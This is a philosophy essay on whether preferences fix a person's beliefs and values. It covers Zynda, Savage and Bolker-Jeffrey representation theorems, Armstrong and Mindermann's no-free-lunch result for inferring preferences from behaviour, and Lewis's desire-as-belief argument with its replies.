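One might reply that the two descriptions differ only in notation, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. On Zynda's view, as Meacham and Weisberg present it, the only real features of a person's beliefs are the ones that all such descriptions share. So it is a fact that the hiker thinks Right World is more likely than Left World, but not that she thinks it is *much* more likely.

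Meacham and Weisberg think Zynda's view discards too much. You would decide instantly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on a certain politician's being an alien, and take longer to choose between two politicians. The natural explanation is that your confidence in the two options differs much more in the first case, but on Zynda's view there are no facts about how large such differences are.

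In this example, though, the objection that the difference is only notation seems fair. The new rule undoes the change to the probabilities, and we couldn't tell from the hiker's choices or her hesitation which numbers she was using. Holmes is a better case for Meacham and Weisberg, because his new beliefs can rank events by likelihood in a different order from his old ones. A realist still needs a reason to think ordinary people are not like Holmes.

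The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* offer the argument that if someone's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, the best explanation seems to be that she has the beliefs and desires the theorem assigns her and acts on them. But people who choose as Allais described don't satisfy the axioms, so this argument doesn't apply to them. It also depends on what makes one explanation better than another.

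### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether simplicity could pick out the right explanation of a person's choices. They are interested in *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine learns what people want by watching them. Most such methods assume that people choose optimally, or optimally apart from random errors. But real mistakes are often systematic, so a machine would have to work out both what a person wants and what mistakes she tends to make.

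We can model a person as having two components. A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each situation, measuring how much she wants to take it. A *planner*, which includes her biases and limits, turns the reward function into behaviour. Even if an observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, any reward function fits her behaviour when paired with the right planner. This is because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly what she does.

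A beginner at chess mostly plays sensible moves and sometimes blunders. We would say she wants to win and can see only a couple of moves ahead, but Armstrong and Mindermann's other pairs produce exactly the same games.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Looks a couple of moves ahead and picks what seems best | Winning is good |
| Produces her actual moves whatever the reward function | Everything is worth 0 |
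| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she actually makes, 0 for any other |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she actually makes, 0 for any other |
| Reverses the reward function, then looks a couple of moves ahead | Losing is good |

If a player wants nothing, her blunders are not mistakes, and if she gets a reward for each move she makes, they are exactly what she wanted. If she picks the move with the lowest reward, every move she makes is the one she wanted least. If she wants to lose, her sensible moves are her mistakes. Ramsey and Savage avoid these possibilities by assuming that the agent's planner maximises expected utility.

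Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simple explanations, doesn't rule out these alternatives, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to produce all the player's moves, so it can't be much simpler than a program that just produces those moves. The three pairs in the middle of the table are hardly longer than that program, because each consists of her moves and a few extra instructions. Occam's razor also doesn't help to decide whether she wants to win or to lose, because the two descriptions differ by little more than two minus signs.

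This result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which "wants to win and sees two moves ahead" is a single symbol and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to reasonable languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign have short programs. Nobody has precisely defined which languages are reasonable.

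They also conjecture that the description we would accept is more complex than the contrived ones, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to separate the influence of the digits from their taste for chocolate.

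People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what it was rational to choose in Allais's paradox. The answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. Savage called his own choices in the paradox a mistake, but an observer who knew only those choices could not tell whether he had a taste for certainty or had made an error.

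A machine that tries to help someone without making assumptions about her planner can therefore go badly wrong. Whatever plan it chooses, some reward function fits her behaviour and makes that plan fall short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Asking her what she wants doesn't automatically solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. If her planner reversed everything, she could want to lose and say that she wants to win.

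People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions we did not learn from observation, and they call these *normative assumptions*. They hope that a machine given a few of them could infer the rest from enough data.

Their result weakens the appeal to the best explanation only if the best explanation is the simplest one. We have other reasons to reject a planner that ignores all rewards, including what we know about how people learn chess and think about a move. But the theorem covers only what a person would do in each situation, not how her brain produces those actions. A realist who relies on evidence about the brain is no longer working out beliefs and values from choices alone. She still has to decide which of the brain's processes count as wanting something and which as mistakes.

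### Starting from beliefs and values

Easwaran proposes starting with probabilities and utilities and asking what an agent who has them ought to prefer, instead of deriving them from the agent's preferences. He begins with a restricted *dominance* principle, which covers cases where one act clearly does better than another. He then extends it with the rule that if you ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, you ought to prefer A to C.

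To see how this works, suppose an agent thinks that heads and tails are equally likely.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

A is better than B however the coin lands. If she should be indifferent between acts that offer the same utilities with the same probabilities, she should be indifferent between B and C. She should therefore prefer A to C, even though C does better if the coin lands tails. With further principles of this kind, Easwaran recovers all the preferences that the expected-utility rule requires, and some that it doesn't determine.

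Easwaran proves that the preferences his principles require are consistent, while a representation theorem has to assume consistency. Someone who thinks Allais's choices are rational can also change one of the principles without rebuilding the whole theory. On his view, an agent has beliefs and values before she has preferences, so she can fail to choose as her beliefs and values require, which a constructivist cannot allow. Easwaran claims only that his view has advantages over the orthodox one, not that he has refuted it.

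His approach takes the probabilities and utilities as given, so they must come from somewhere other than preferences. Meacham and Weisberg think belief and desire are ideas we have inherited from everyday psychology, and that saying more exactly what they are will take serious empirical work.

We may be able to put numbers on beliefs without looking at choices. In a short book on measuring belief, Elliott contrasts methods that use preferences with *epistemic* methods, which use relations between beliefs. For instance, we could ask the hiker, without offering her a prize, whether she is more confident of Left World than of getting one of five particular sequences in three coin tosses. Even someone who cared about nothing could answer that. But we would learn nothing about what she wants, so we would have to measure her values separately.

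## Can the same preferences be divided into belief and value in more than one way?

Zynda's alternative degrees of belief needed a new rule for combining them with values, so insisting on the expected-utility rule would exclude them. But even under that rule, a person's choices often fit more than one combination of beliefs and values. A theorist can often describe her as more confident of something and less concerned about it, and still account for all her choices.

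### Utilities that vary with the state

Suppose the hiker is indifferent between winning $10 if she is in Left World and winning $10 if she is in Right World. Savage would infer that she thinks the two worlds equally likely. But she would also be indifferent if she thought Left World four times as likely as Right World and valued $10 only a quarter as much there, perhaps because money matters less near a rich and generous city.

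We can do the same with any state. If we multiply its probability by some positive number and divide every utility in that state by the same number, each product of probability and utility stays the same. The probabilities may no longer add up to 1, so we divide them all by their total, which divides every expected utility by that total too. At the fork, multiplying Left World's 0.5 by 4 gives 2, and Right World still has 0.5. Dividing both by their total, 2.5, gives 0.8 and 0.2.

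| | Left World (probability 0.8) | Right World (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | golden city: 0.25 | swamp: −0.5 |
| Go right | badlands: −0.25 | village: 0.5 |

Left now scores 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.1 and right scores −0.1. Both are 0.4 times the original scores, so she still goes left.

Savage's theorem leaves this possible, since its probability function is unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. His State Neutrality axiom doesn't guarantee that, because it concerns only how the hiker *ranks* outcomes, and dividing their utilities by 4 doesn't change the ranking. The theorist has to assume that $10 is worth the same to her in both worlds, and can't test this assumption by observing her choices between bets.

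Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane examined this problem in two 1990 papers, including *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief*. The beliefs we infer from someone's preferences can depend on which currency we assume is worth the same to her in every case. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and a traveller is indifferent between a promise of $1 in the first case and a promise of $1 in the second. If dollars are worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks the cases are equally likely. But if yen are worth the same to her in both, she must think the 100-yen case is twice as likely, since $1 buys half as many yen in that case.

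Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows that any probability function will fit a person's preferences if it gives a nonzero probability to every state she thinks possible and we adjust her utilities to match. The function can even make one event more likely than another when she thinks the reverse.

### Bolker's theorem

Jeffrey's theory has no separate states and outcomes, but it too allows the same preferences to be separated into belief and value in more than one way. Bolker's theorem applies to an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy Averaging and Impartiality. If every proposition she considers can be divided further, and some technical conditions hold, there are probabilities P and desirabilities V for which she ranks propositions by V.

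Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out how much this leaves open. Another pair, P′ and V′, fits the same preferences if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d for which

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

for every proposition A. In addition, ad − bc must be positive, cV(A) + d must be positive for every A, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. If c is 0, then d is 1, and only the zero and unit of desirability can change, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Any other value of c changes at least some of the probabilities too, unless the agent is indifferent between all propositions.

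The new pair works because of how probability combines with value. Let Q(A) be P(A) × V(A), which Bolker calls "discounted desirability". If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), and likewise Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B). This equation for Q is Jeffrey's equation with both sides multiplied by the probability of "A or B". The new probability, P′ = cQ + dP, and the new discounted desirability, Q′ = aQ + bP, are mixtures of P and Q, so they add up in the same way. Therefore V′ = Q′/P′ also obeys Jeffrey's equation.

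The order of preference also stays the same, because

V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc) × (V(A) − V(B)) / [(cV(A) + d) × (cV(B) + d)].

Both factors in the denominator are positive, and so is ad − bc. V′(A) is therefore greater than V′(B) exactly when V(A) is greater than V(B).

The formulas are simpler if we set the desirability of a certain truth, such as "it will either rain or not", to 0. Good news then has positive desirability and bad news has negative desirability. This also makes d equal to 1, so P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cV(A)). A positive c makes good news more probable and bad news less probable, and a negative c does the opposite. Propositions that are neither good nor bad news on balance keep their probabilities, so the agent's preferences do determine how likely she thinks they are. Ramsey's method also began with a proposition whose truth made no difference to the agent.

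### An optimist at the fork

In Jeffrey's framework, the hiker also has probabilities for her own choice. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to go left or right, and that her choice is independent of which world she is in. Each combination of path and world then has a probability of 1/4, and the average value is 0. Imagine an optimist whose beliefs and values come from the formulas with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

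| | Hiker's probability | Hiker's value | Optimist's probability | Optimist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, go left (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Left World, go right (badlands) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right World, go left (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.667 |
| Right World, go right (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

For the optimist, going left has a probability of 0.375 + 0.1875 = 0.5625 and a value of

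(0.375 × 0.667 + 0.1875 × (−0.667)) / 0.5625 = 0.222.

Going right has a value of −0.286, so she goes left, as the hiker does.

Their beliefs are quite different, though. Both think the two worlds equally likely, but the optimist expects whichever path she takes to turn out well. Her probability for Left World is 0.375/0.5625 = 2/3 conditional on going left and 0.286 conditional on going right, while the hiker's is 1/2 in either case. The optimist also likes the city less than the hiker does and minds the badlands more, which offsets her hopeful beliefs.

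Even the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes have changed. On any scale that fits the hiker's answers about lotteries, the gap between the swamp and the village is twice the gap between the village and the city. For the optimist, the gap between the swamp and the village is four times the gap between the village and the city.

Bringing in a coin toss, as in the following example, does not tell the two apart. Suppose each hears that either the coin has landed heads and she will reach the city, or it has landed tails and she will end up in the badlands. The hiker thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, so the news is worth 0 to her. The optimist thinks the city is three times as likely as the badlands, so the news is worth 0.75 × 0.667 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0 to her as well.

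Von Neumann and Morgenstern would insist that the odds are even, which would rule out the optimist's values, but Jeffrey's theory uses the agent's own odds. Broome explains that other theories determine probabilities and utilities more precisely because they use more preferences, including preferences about gambles that may be causally impossible.

If the hiker can conceive of nothing better than the city or worse than the badlands, her preferences allow c to be any number between −1 and 1. Her probability of going left and reaching the city could then be anything between 0 and 0.5. With c = −0.5, she would be a pessimist who takes going left as evidence of Right World. So we can't even tell from her preferences whether she thinks the city or the badlands more likely.

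The hiker and the optimist will go on ranking their options the same way after learning new evidence, as long as both update by conditioning. When an agent learns E, the value of A becomes whatever the value of "A and E" was before, and the two already rank all such combinations alike. Suppose the shepherd would tell his story about selling cheese with probability 0.8 in Right World and 0.2 in Left World, whichever path the listener takes. After hearing it, the hiker scores left at −0.2 and right at 0.2, and the optimist scores them at −0.222 and 0.182, so both go right.

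We also can't tell them apart by asking what they believe, because they rank their possible answers the same way. If both say that the choice of path is no evidence about the world, only the hiker is reporting her beliefs accurately.

### When values have no limits

The freedom disappears if there is no limit to how good or how bad a proposition can be. If c is positive, cV + d will be negative for a bad enough proposition, and if c is negative, it will be negative for a good enough one. Since probabilities cannot be negative, c must be 0. The agent's preferences then determine all her probabilities.

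Removing only one of the limits isn't enough. Suppose an agent's desirabilities lie between −1 and 1 and come as close to 1 as we like without reaching it. With a = 1, b = 0, c = −1 and d = 1, a desirability of V becomes V/(1 − V), which has no upper limit. A proposition with a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 0.99 now has a probability of 0.001 and a desirability of 99. So we couldn't tell from someone's preferences whether she gives something good a 1 in 10 chance, or gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance and values it a hundred times as much. Broome remarks that unbounded desirabilities need not mean that anything is extremely desirable.

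Savage's theory cannot allow unlimited values, because of the *St Petersburg paradox*. If there are outcomes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, we can construct a gamble with a 1/2 chance of the first, a 1/4 chance of the second, a 1/8 chance of the third, and so on. Each outcome adds 1 to the gamble's expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Jeffrey's theory can allow unlimited values because it does not let us assign these probabilities to the outcomes at will.

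It is hard to say what would show that a real person's values are unlimited in both directions. She might rank no proposition as best or worst, but so might someone whose values have limits. Jeffrey stated an exact condition on preferences, but Broome finds it "intuitively opaque". Unlimited values therefore solve the mathematical problem but give an observer little practical help.

### Probability and value on an equal footing

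In 2009, Vladimir Nesov made an observation close to Bolker's. If every utility is positive and we rescale them so that their average is 1, then Q behaves like a probability, because it is never negative, adds over mutually exclusive propositions, and totals 1. Nesov called it "shouldness". The agent ranks propositions by Q(A)/P(A). When she learns B, she conditions both Q and P on it and ranks by Q(A | B)/P(A | B).

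The optimist's beliefs are an example of Q. Rescaling the hiker's values in Nesov's way gives 1.5 for the city, 0.5 for the badlands, 0.75 for the swamp and 1.25 for the village. Multiplying each by the hiker's probability of 1/4 gives 0.375, 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.3125, which are the optimist's probabilities. The optimist's values are 2 − 2P/Q, so P and Q have swapped the roles they had for the hiker.

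Nesov concluded that choosing prior probabilities is part of specifying an agent's preferences, and that we cannot finish choosing them without considering what the agent values. This seems right if we start from a complete preference ranking and ask which probabilities fit it. But it doesn't follow that someone studying the weather must first consider her values.

Preferences still limit the probabilities. For example, no values could explain Herrmann's preferences about fine weather, a billion dollars and nuclear war if he thought the billion dollars was at least as likely as the fine weather.

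Scott Garrabrant turned Nesov's observation into a picture, which Abram Demski later explained using the fork example. Each proposition is an arrow that starts at the origin. Its horizontal length is P and its vertical length is Q, so its slope is V. The agent prefers steeper upward arrows. If A and B cannot both be true, we can find the arrow for "A or B" by laying their arrows end to end.

We can now rotate or stretch the whole picture. The arrows keep their order as long as we don't turn the picture into its mirror image and every arrow still points to the right. But their horizontal and vertical lengths change, so some of what we called belief becomes value and vice versa. If values are unlimited, we lose this freedom, because some arrows point almost straight up and others almost straight down. Tilting the picture either way would then make some arrow point left, which would mean a negative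 probability.

Demski takes this to support his case against utility functions. Some of his readers suspected a mathematical trick, because a ranking gives us no reason to call the horizontal length "probability". That objection seems fair if the picture is meant to explain what belief is, but not if the claim is only that a ranking doesn't show which part of a preference is belief and which part is value.

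A two-dimensional picture is enough because of the Impartiality axiom. In his notes for the symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker explains that the axiom contributes nothing else, and he asks what a third dimension would mean.

Finance has a practical use for exchanging probability and value. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and an extra dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to investors in a slump. If we ignore interest, a promise of $1 in a slump will cost $0.60 and a promise of $1 in a boom will cost $0.40. Traders call 0.6 and 0.4 *risk-neutral probabilities*. They can price a share that will be worth $100 in a boom and $50 in a slump at 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = $70, as though an extra dollar were worth the same in a boom as in a slump.

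This is the same exchange between belief and value that state-dependent utilities allow. Traders who use the 0.6 need not expect slumps 60 per cent of the time. We can't tell from the share price how likely investors think a slump is, though records of past slumps may indicate how likely they ought to think it.

### Different minds or different notation?

The hiker and the optimist might be the same person described in two notations, just as a rod can be described as 1 metre or 100 centimetres long. Elliott proposes a test for this, starting from an unusual way to measure length. If we replace each length x with 10 to the power of x, rods of 2 and 3 metres have lengths of 100 and 1,000. Laid end to end, they have a length of 100,000, so lengths multiply instead of adding. We would have to rewrite the laws of physics for the new numbers, but the rewritten laws would describe the same facts.

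On Elliott's view, a new description of an agent is merely a change of notation if it meets two conditions. Each new number must depend only on the old number it replaces, and credences and utilities must remain separate quantities that can vary independently. Zynda's descriptions meet both conditions, but state-dependent utilities violate the first, because they replace a single value for $10 with a different value in each world, which no rule for converting one number into another could do.

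Elliott applies the test to theories like Savage's, but the optimist would fail it too. The hiker gives the four combinations of path and world the same probability, while the optimist gives each a different one. A realist should therefore regard the hiker and the optimist as different minds. A constructivist will disagree, because on that view their beliefs are nothing more than the preferences they share.

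### Counting people's wants but not their beliefs

The difference between the two matters when someone else makes the decision. Some economists have proposed that governments should respect what people want but need not respect their estimates of probability. Broome had argued for this approach, but his 1990 paper presents an objection to it.

The approach needs outcomes that people value independently of their beliefs. One of Savage's examples is a refreshing swim with friends. But how much someone wants to swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and how much she minds cramp depends on how likely she thinks it is that she would drown. Bolker's theorem assumes that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones in this way, so it leaves no outcomes for the government to start from. Broome thinks the objection is strong but perhaps not conclusive, because complete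 possible worlds might serve as outcomes.

Suppose a guide at the fork has good evidence that the probability of Left World is 0.3 whichever path anyone takes, and she combines this figure with each traveller's own values. For the hiker, left scores −0.05 and right scores 0.05, so the guide sends her right. For the optimist, left scores −0.267 and right scores −0.32, so the guide sends her left. The two travellers have the same preferences about everything, so the guide could not have learned from their choices that they needed different advice.

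### Ways to settle the division

One response is to accept that the division is partly indefinite. Herrmann and colleagues describe the spread of probabilities in Jeffrey's framework as a built-in form of imprecision. This may suit a traveller who has no settled opinion about how her choice relates to the world she is in, but it suits the hiker less well, because she is sure there is no connection.

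Savage's requirement that states be independent of acts would rule out the optimist. If each world must have the same probability whichever path the agent takes, then c has to be 0 at this fork. But, as with the smoker, the theorist would have to know what the agent believes before applying the requirement, and applying it to a real optimist would misdescribe them. The requirement also doesn't rule out state-dependent utilities, which can change the probabilities of the worlds while keeping them independent of the path.

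Another option is to give the agent more things to rank. *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* (Bradley 1998) adds sentences such as "if I go left, I will reach the city". Their probabilities follow the philosopher Ernest Adams's rule that the probability of "if A, then B" is the probability of B given A. Bradley proves that a rational ranking of these sentences determines a single probability function, and also determines desirabilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

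His theorem keeps the link with preference, but it requires people to have preferences about conditionals, and it needs a suitable account of what conditionals are. David Lewis showed in 1976 that, apart from trivial cases, Adams's rule cannot hold for all conditionals if they are ordinary propositions.

Joyce (1999) thinks Jeffrey's theory is right not to fix a unique set of probabilities, because reasonable conditions on preferences should not be enough to determine what someone believes. He suggests adding the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely than others, and conditions those judgements must satisfy.

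A single judgement can be enough to choose among Bolker's pairs. Suppose the hiker judges that she is exactly as likely to end up in the city as in the badlands. If P gives them the same probability, P′ does too only if c × V(city) = c × V(badlands). Since she prefers the city, c must be 0. But this requires a way to learn her judgements other than watching her choose, and many economists don't want to rely on such a method.

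This is not a serious problem for a realist, because beliefs have causes as well as effects, so we can ask what the hiker has seen and been told. If nothing in her experience connects the path she takes with the world she is in, we have some reason to think she doesn't believe they are connected, although people do believe things without evidence.

Changes of taste can also help, even though new evidence cannot. Suppose the hiker tires of cities and now rates the village at 2. In the original description, one value changes and her beliefs stay the same. If we describe her before and after with the optimist's formula, P(1 + 0.5V), and rescale the results to add up to 1, her probability for Right World rises from 0.5 to 0.58 just because she likes the village more. Whatever the value of d, her probabilities all stay the same only if c = 0.

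An observer who knew that only her tastes had changed could therefore rule out the optimist's description. But he would need evidence other than her choices, such as having walked with her all day without meeting a shepherd.

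## Can wanting something be a kind of believing?

Bolker's theorem lets a theorist redescribe part of a preference as belief, but every such description still contains both beliefs and values. A more radical idea is that a desire is itself a belief about what would be good. In *Desire as belief* (1988), David Lewis, who sided with Hume, wrote this idea as an equation and tried to prove that no rational agent could satisfy it.

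Lewis imagines an opponent who describes a department choosing between two candidates. Suppose Clare, a member of the department, would not enjoy working with one of them but votes for him because she believes hiring him would be good. A follower of Hume would say she must also have wanted to do what was good, while Lewis's opponent would say her belief was enough to motivate her vote.

Let A be "he gets the job", and let A° (pronounced "A-halo") be "it would be good if he got the job". The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that

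V(A) = P(A°)

for every proposition A and every rational agent. If Clare is 50 per cent confident that his getting the job would be good, she should give it a value of 0.5. The scale therefore runs from 0, for what she is certain is not good, to 1, for what she is certain is good. The thesis concerns only rational agents, since ordinary people often want things they believe to be bad.

### Lewis's proof

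The proof also needs *Invariance*, the premise that learning A doesn't change the value of A. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, shows how this follows from Jeffrey's equation if the values of complete outcomes stay fixed. The equation weights each world by its probability given A. Learning A rules out only worlds where A is false, so the weights stay the same.

Now suppose Clare satisfies the thesis both before and after learning that he got the job. Before, V(A) is P(A°). Afterwards, it is P(A° | A). Since V(A) has not changed,

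P(A° | A) = P(A°).

In other words, A and A° must be probabilistically independent. Clare's beliefs might happen to meet this condition, but they can stop meeting it when she learns something new.

Suppose she at first thinks that A and A° are independent and each 50 per cent likely. A colleague she trusts completely then tells her, "If hiring him wouldn't be good, they'll hire him anyway." This rules out one of the four combinations and leaves the other three equally likely.

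| | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| He gets the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He gets the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He doesn't get it, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He doesn't get it, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

A and A° now each have a probability of 2/3. If they were still independent, the probability of both would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but it is 1/3. Under the thesis, Clare must therefore value his getting the job at 2/3 now and at 1/2 once she learns that he got it, which contradicts Invariance.

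The same thing happens with any starting probabilities that leave all four combinations possible. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that it doesn't help to require only that desire and belief be nearly equal, because the gap can be large. If Clare had started at 1 per cent for each proposition, the remark would have raised P(A°) to about 50 per cent while P(A° | A) stayed at 1 per cent.

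This is the simpler of two proofs and comes from Lewis's *Desire as belief II* (1996). Others added similar results, including Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995).

### Keeping facts and values apart

The colleague's remark mixes a claim about what the department will do with a claim about what would be good. Bradley and List show that the thesis and Invariance can both hold if an agent keeps these two kinds of claim separate. They divide each possible world into a factual state and an evaluative state, and the world's probability is the product of the two states' probabilities. Learning a fact then never changes a belief that is purely about value, so the independence condition still holds whatever facts the agent learns.

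Williams also suspects that the proof's weak point is its assumption about learning. Even if a rational agent always updates by conditioning, there may be propositions that nobody could coherently learn without also learning something else.

Bradley and List's solution does not fully cover Clare's case. If she thinks her department usually chooses well, the candidate's getting the job is evidence that it is good. Whether it would be good also depends on facts, such as how well he teaches, so A°, the claim that it would be good, is not purely about value. Bradley and List think the least objectionable version of the thesis applies only to complete descriptions of the facts, so Clare's desire that he get the job need not equal her confidence that it would be good.

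They argue that we have no reason to accept Invariance where facts and values are correlated. In their example, someone who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres would prefer athletic merit to depend mainly on jumping. If she learned that she was going to run a fast 100 metres, she might prefer merit to depend on sprinting. Her evaluation of a world, including its standards of merit, thus changes with her beliefs about the facts.

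### Does good news lose its value once we know it?

Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) make a stronger objection in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*. They argue that Invariance contradicts Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used in his proof.

On the usual interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. A certain truth is no news at all, so its value is always 0. It follows from Jeffrey's equation that

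P(A) × V(A) + P(not A) × V(not A) = 0.

V(A) gets closer to 0 as A becomes more probable, and reaches 0 when A is certain. Suppose the shopper values a hot weekend 2.5 units more than a cold one. If she thinks hot weather is 70 per cent likely, it is worth 0.75 and cold weather −1.75. If a forecast raises the probability to 95 per cent, hot weather is worth 0.125 and cold weather −2.375. Similarly, someone who is almost sure of surviving the day would not be excited to learn that she will, but would be devastated to learn that she won't. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they do not already have.

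But the gap between hot and cold weather is 2.5 throughout, and only the zero point has moved. If we keep the values of worlds fixed, as Williams does, the value of a truth we are certain of changes when good or bad news arrives, and Invariance holds. Bradley and Stefánsson mention this alternative and accept that the change in V(A) doesn't change the ranking of worlds. Their objection therefore seems right if value means news value, but Lewis could avoid it by choosing a different scale.

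Giving up Invariance in this way also doesn't make the simple thesis more believable. Whatever Clare learned would come to have the same value as any truth she was certain of. The thesis would then require her to be exactly as confident that a friend's recovery was good, on learning of it, as she would be that the friend's death was good, on learning of that.

Lewis also argues separately for Invariance, on the ground that a fully described possibility already settles what is good. He asks how good it would be if pain were the only good and we were all about to suffer terribly forever. He answers that he must value this possibility highly, although he gives it almost no credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a description this complete would have to include how good it is that pain is good, and eventually how good the whole possibility is, even though that possibility includes the claim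 about its own goodness. The desire-as-belief thesis does not need claims that evaluate themselves, and Bradley and List's framework does not allow them.

### Two friends overboard

Bradley and Stefánsson also give a counterexample that does not depend on Invariance. Your friends Ann and Bob fall off a boat, and both will drown unless someone helps. You are 95 per cent confident that it would be good if Ann survived, and equally confident about Bob. You also think it would be about twice as good if both survived as if only one did. By the thesis, Ann's survival has a value of 0.95, so the survival of both should have a value of about 1.9. But the thesis also says that this value is a probability, and no probability can be higher than 1.

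The thesis requires you to be no more than about 50 per cent confident that Ann's survival would be good. If six friends had fallen overboard, you could be no more than about 17 per cent confident that any one friend's survival would be good.

"Twice as good" normally has no meaning on a utility scale, but the desire-as-belief thesis gives the scale a fixed zero and unit. If it is certainly bad for both to drown, "twice as good" means you would be indifferent between Ann surviving for certain and a coin flip that decides whether both survive or neither does. That indifference does not seem irrational.

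Your confidence that something is good measures how sure you are, not how good you think it is. This is a more serious problem for the thesis than Lewis's proof, because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about how people learn.

### Desire as expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires something to the degree that she expects good from it. If G₁ is the proposition that the world is good to degree g₁, and so on, then

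V(A) = g₁ × P(G₁ | A) + g₂ × P(G₂ | A) + …

Suppose Clare thinks that if the candidate gets the job, there is a 50 per cent chance that the world will be good to degree 10, a 30 per cent chance of degree 4 and a 20 per cent chance of degree −5. She should then value his getting it at 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × (−5) = 5.2. The formula also applies to Ann and Bob, since you can be almost certain that the world will be good to degree 1 if only Ann survives and to degree 2 if both survive.

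Broome's thesis is consistent with decision theory because, as Bradley and Stefánsson show, it is Jeffrey's equation with the worlds sorted by how good they are. What Clare wants depends on how good she thinks the world will be given that he gets the job, not on her confidence in a separate proposition that his getting it is good.

It is tempting to suppose that there is such a proposition, and that its probability always equals the conditional one. For simplicity, suppose there are only two levels of goodness, and let H be "something good happens". We would then want

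P(A°) = P(H | A).

The colleague's remark shows why no ordinary proposition can play this role. If both sides start at 1/2, the remark raises P(A°) to 2/3. But it doesn't rule out any world in which the candidate gets the job, so P(H | A) stays at 1/2. Lewis's 1976 result about the probabilities of conditionals shows this in general.

Broome's account links desires to beliefs about how good complete outcomes are. Williams explains that an opponent of Hume might find something missing here, because we naturally think a simpler belief, such as "giving this money to charity is good", can motivate someone too.

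### Did Lewis beg the question?

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, accepts Invariance but thinks Lewis's proof begs the question. He derives P(A°) = P(H | A) from the desire-as-belief thesis together with principles Lewis accepts. He concludes that a credence in A° is really a credence conditional on A, so learning A would leave it unchanged and the independence condition would always hold. Lewis's proof treats A and A° as logically independent, which someone who accepts the thesis would deny.

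But given the colleague's remark, Campbell's equation fails if A° is a set of possible worlds, as Lewis took propositions to be. So Campbell's argument seems to show that the thesis requires A° to be something other than an ordinary proposition. Campbell expects Lewis to appeal to the 1976 result, and answers that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave and that the result is controversial.

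Huw Price had suggested another formula in 1989:

V(A) = P(A° | A).

Lewis's proof doesn't apply to Price's formula, because learning A changes neither side of it. Lewis replied that the formula amounts to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. He didn't try to refute this view, but called it "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". Campbell reads Lewis as objecting that it would make any two rational people with the same beliefs want the same things, which was a stronger claim than the one Lewis had set out to test.

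Campbell thinks his version avoids this complaint because H can differ from person to person. Two people could then agree about every fact and still measure outcomes by different standards.

### Could the meaning of "good" change with the believer?

The desire-as-belief thesis requires a single proposition A° that works for every rational agent at all times. Hájek and Pettit suggest that each state of mind could have its own A°. When the colleague's remark changed Clare's credences, the sentence "it would be good if he got the job" might also have come to stand for a different set of worlds, one with the probability the thesis requires.

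Lewis had considered this reply and called it "too easy". For almost any value between 0 and 1, we can find a proposition with that probability, perhaps one about coin tosses, but nothing would make it a proposition about what is good.

Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of ethics let the meaning of "good" or "right" depend on the speaker. On one, "it is good that A" means "I approve of A". On another, the right act is the one that maximises expected goodness according to the agent's credences, so which act is right can change when those credences do.

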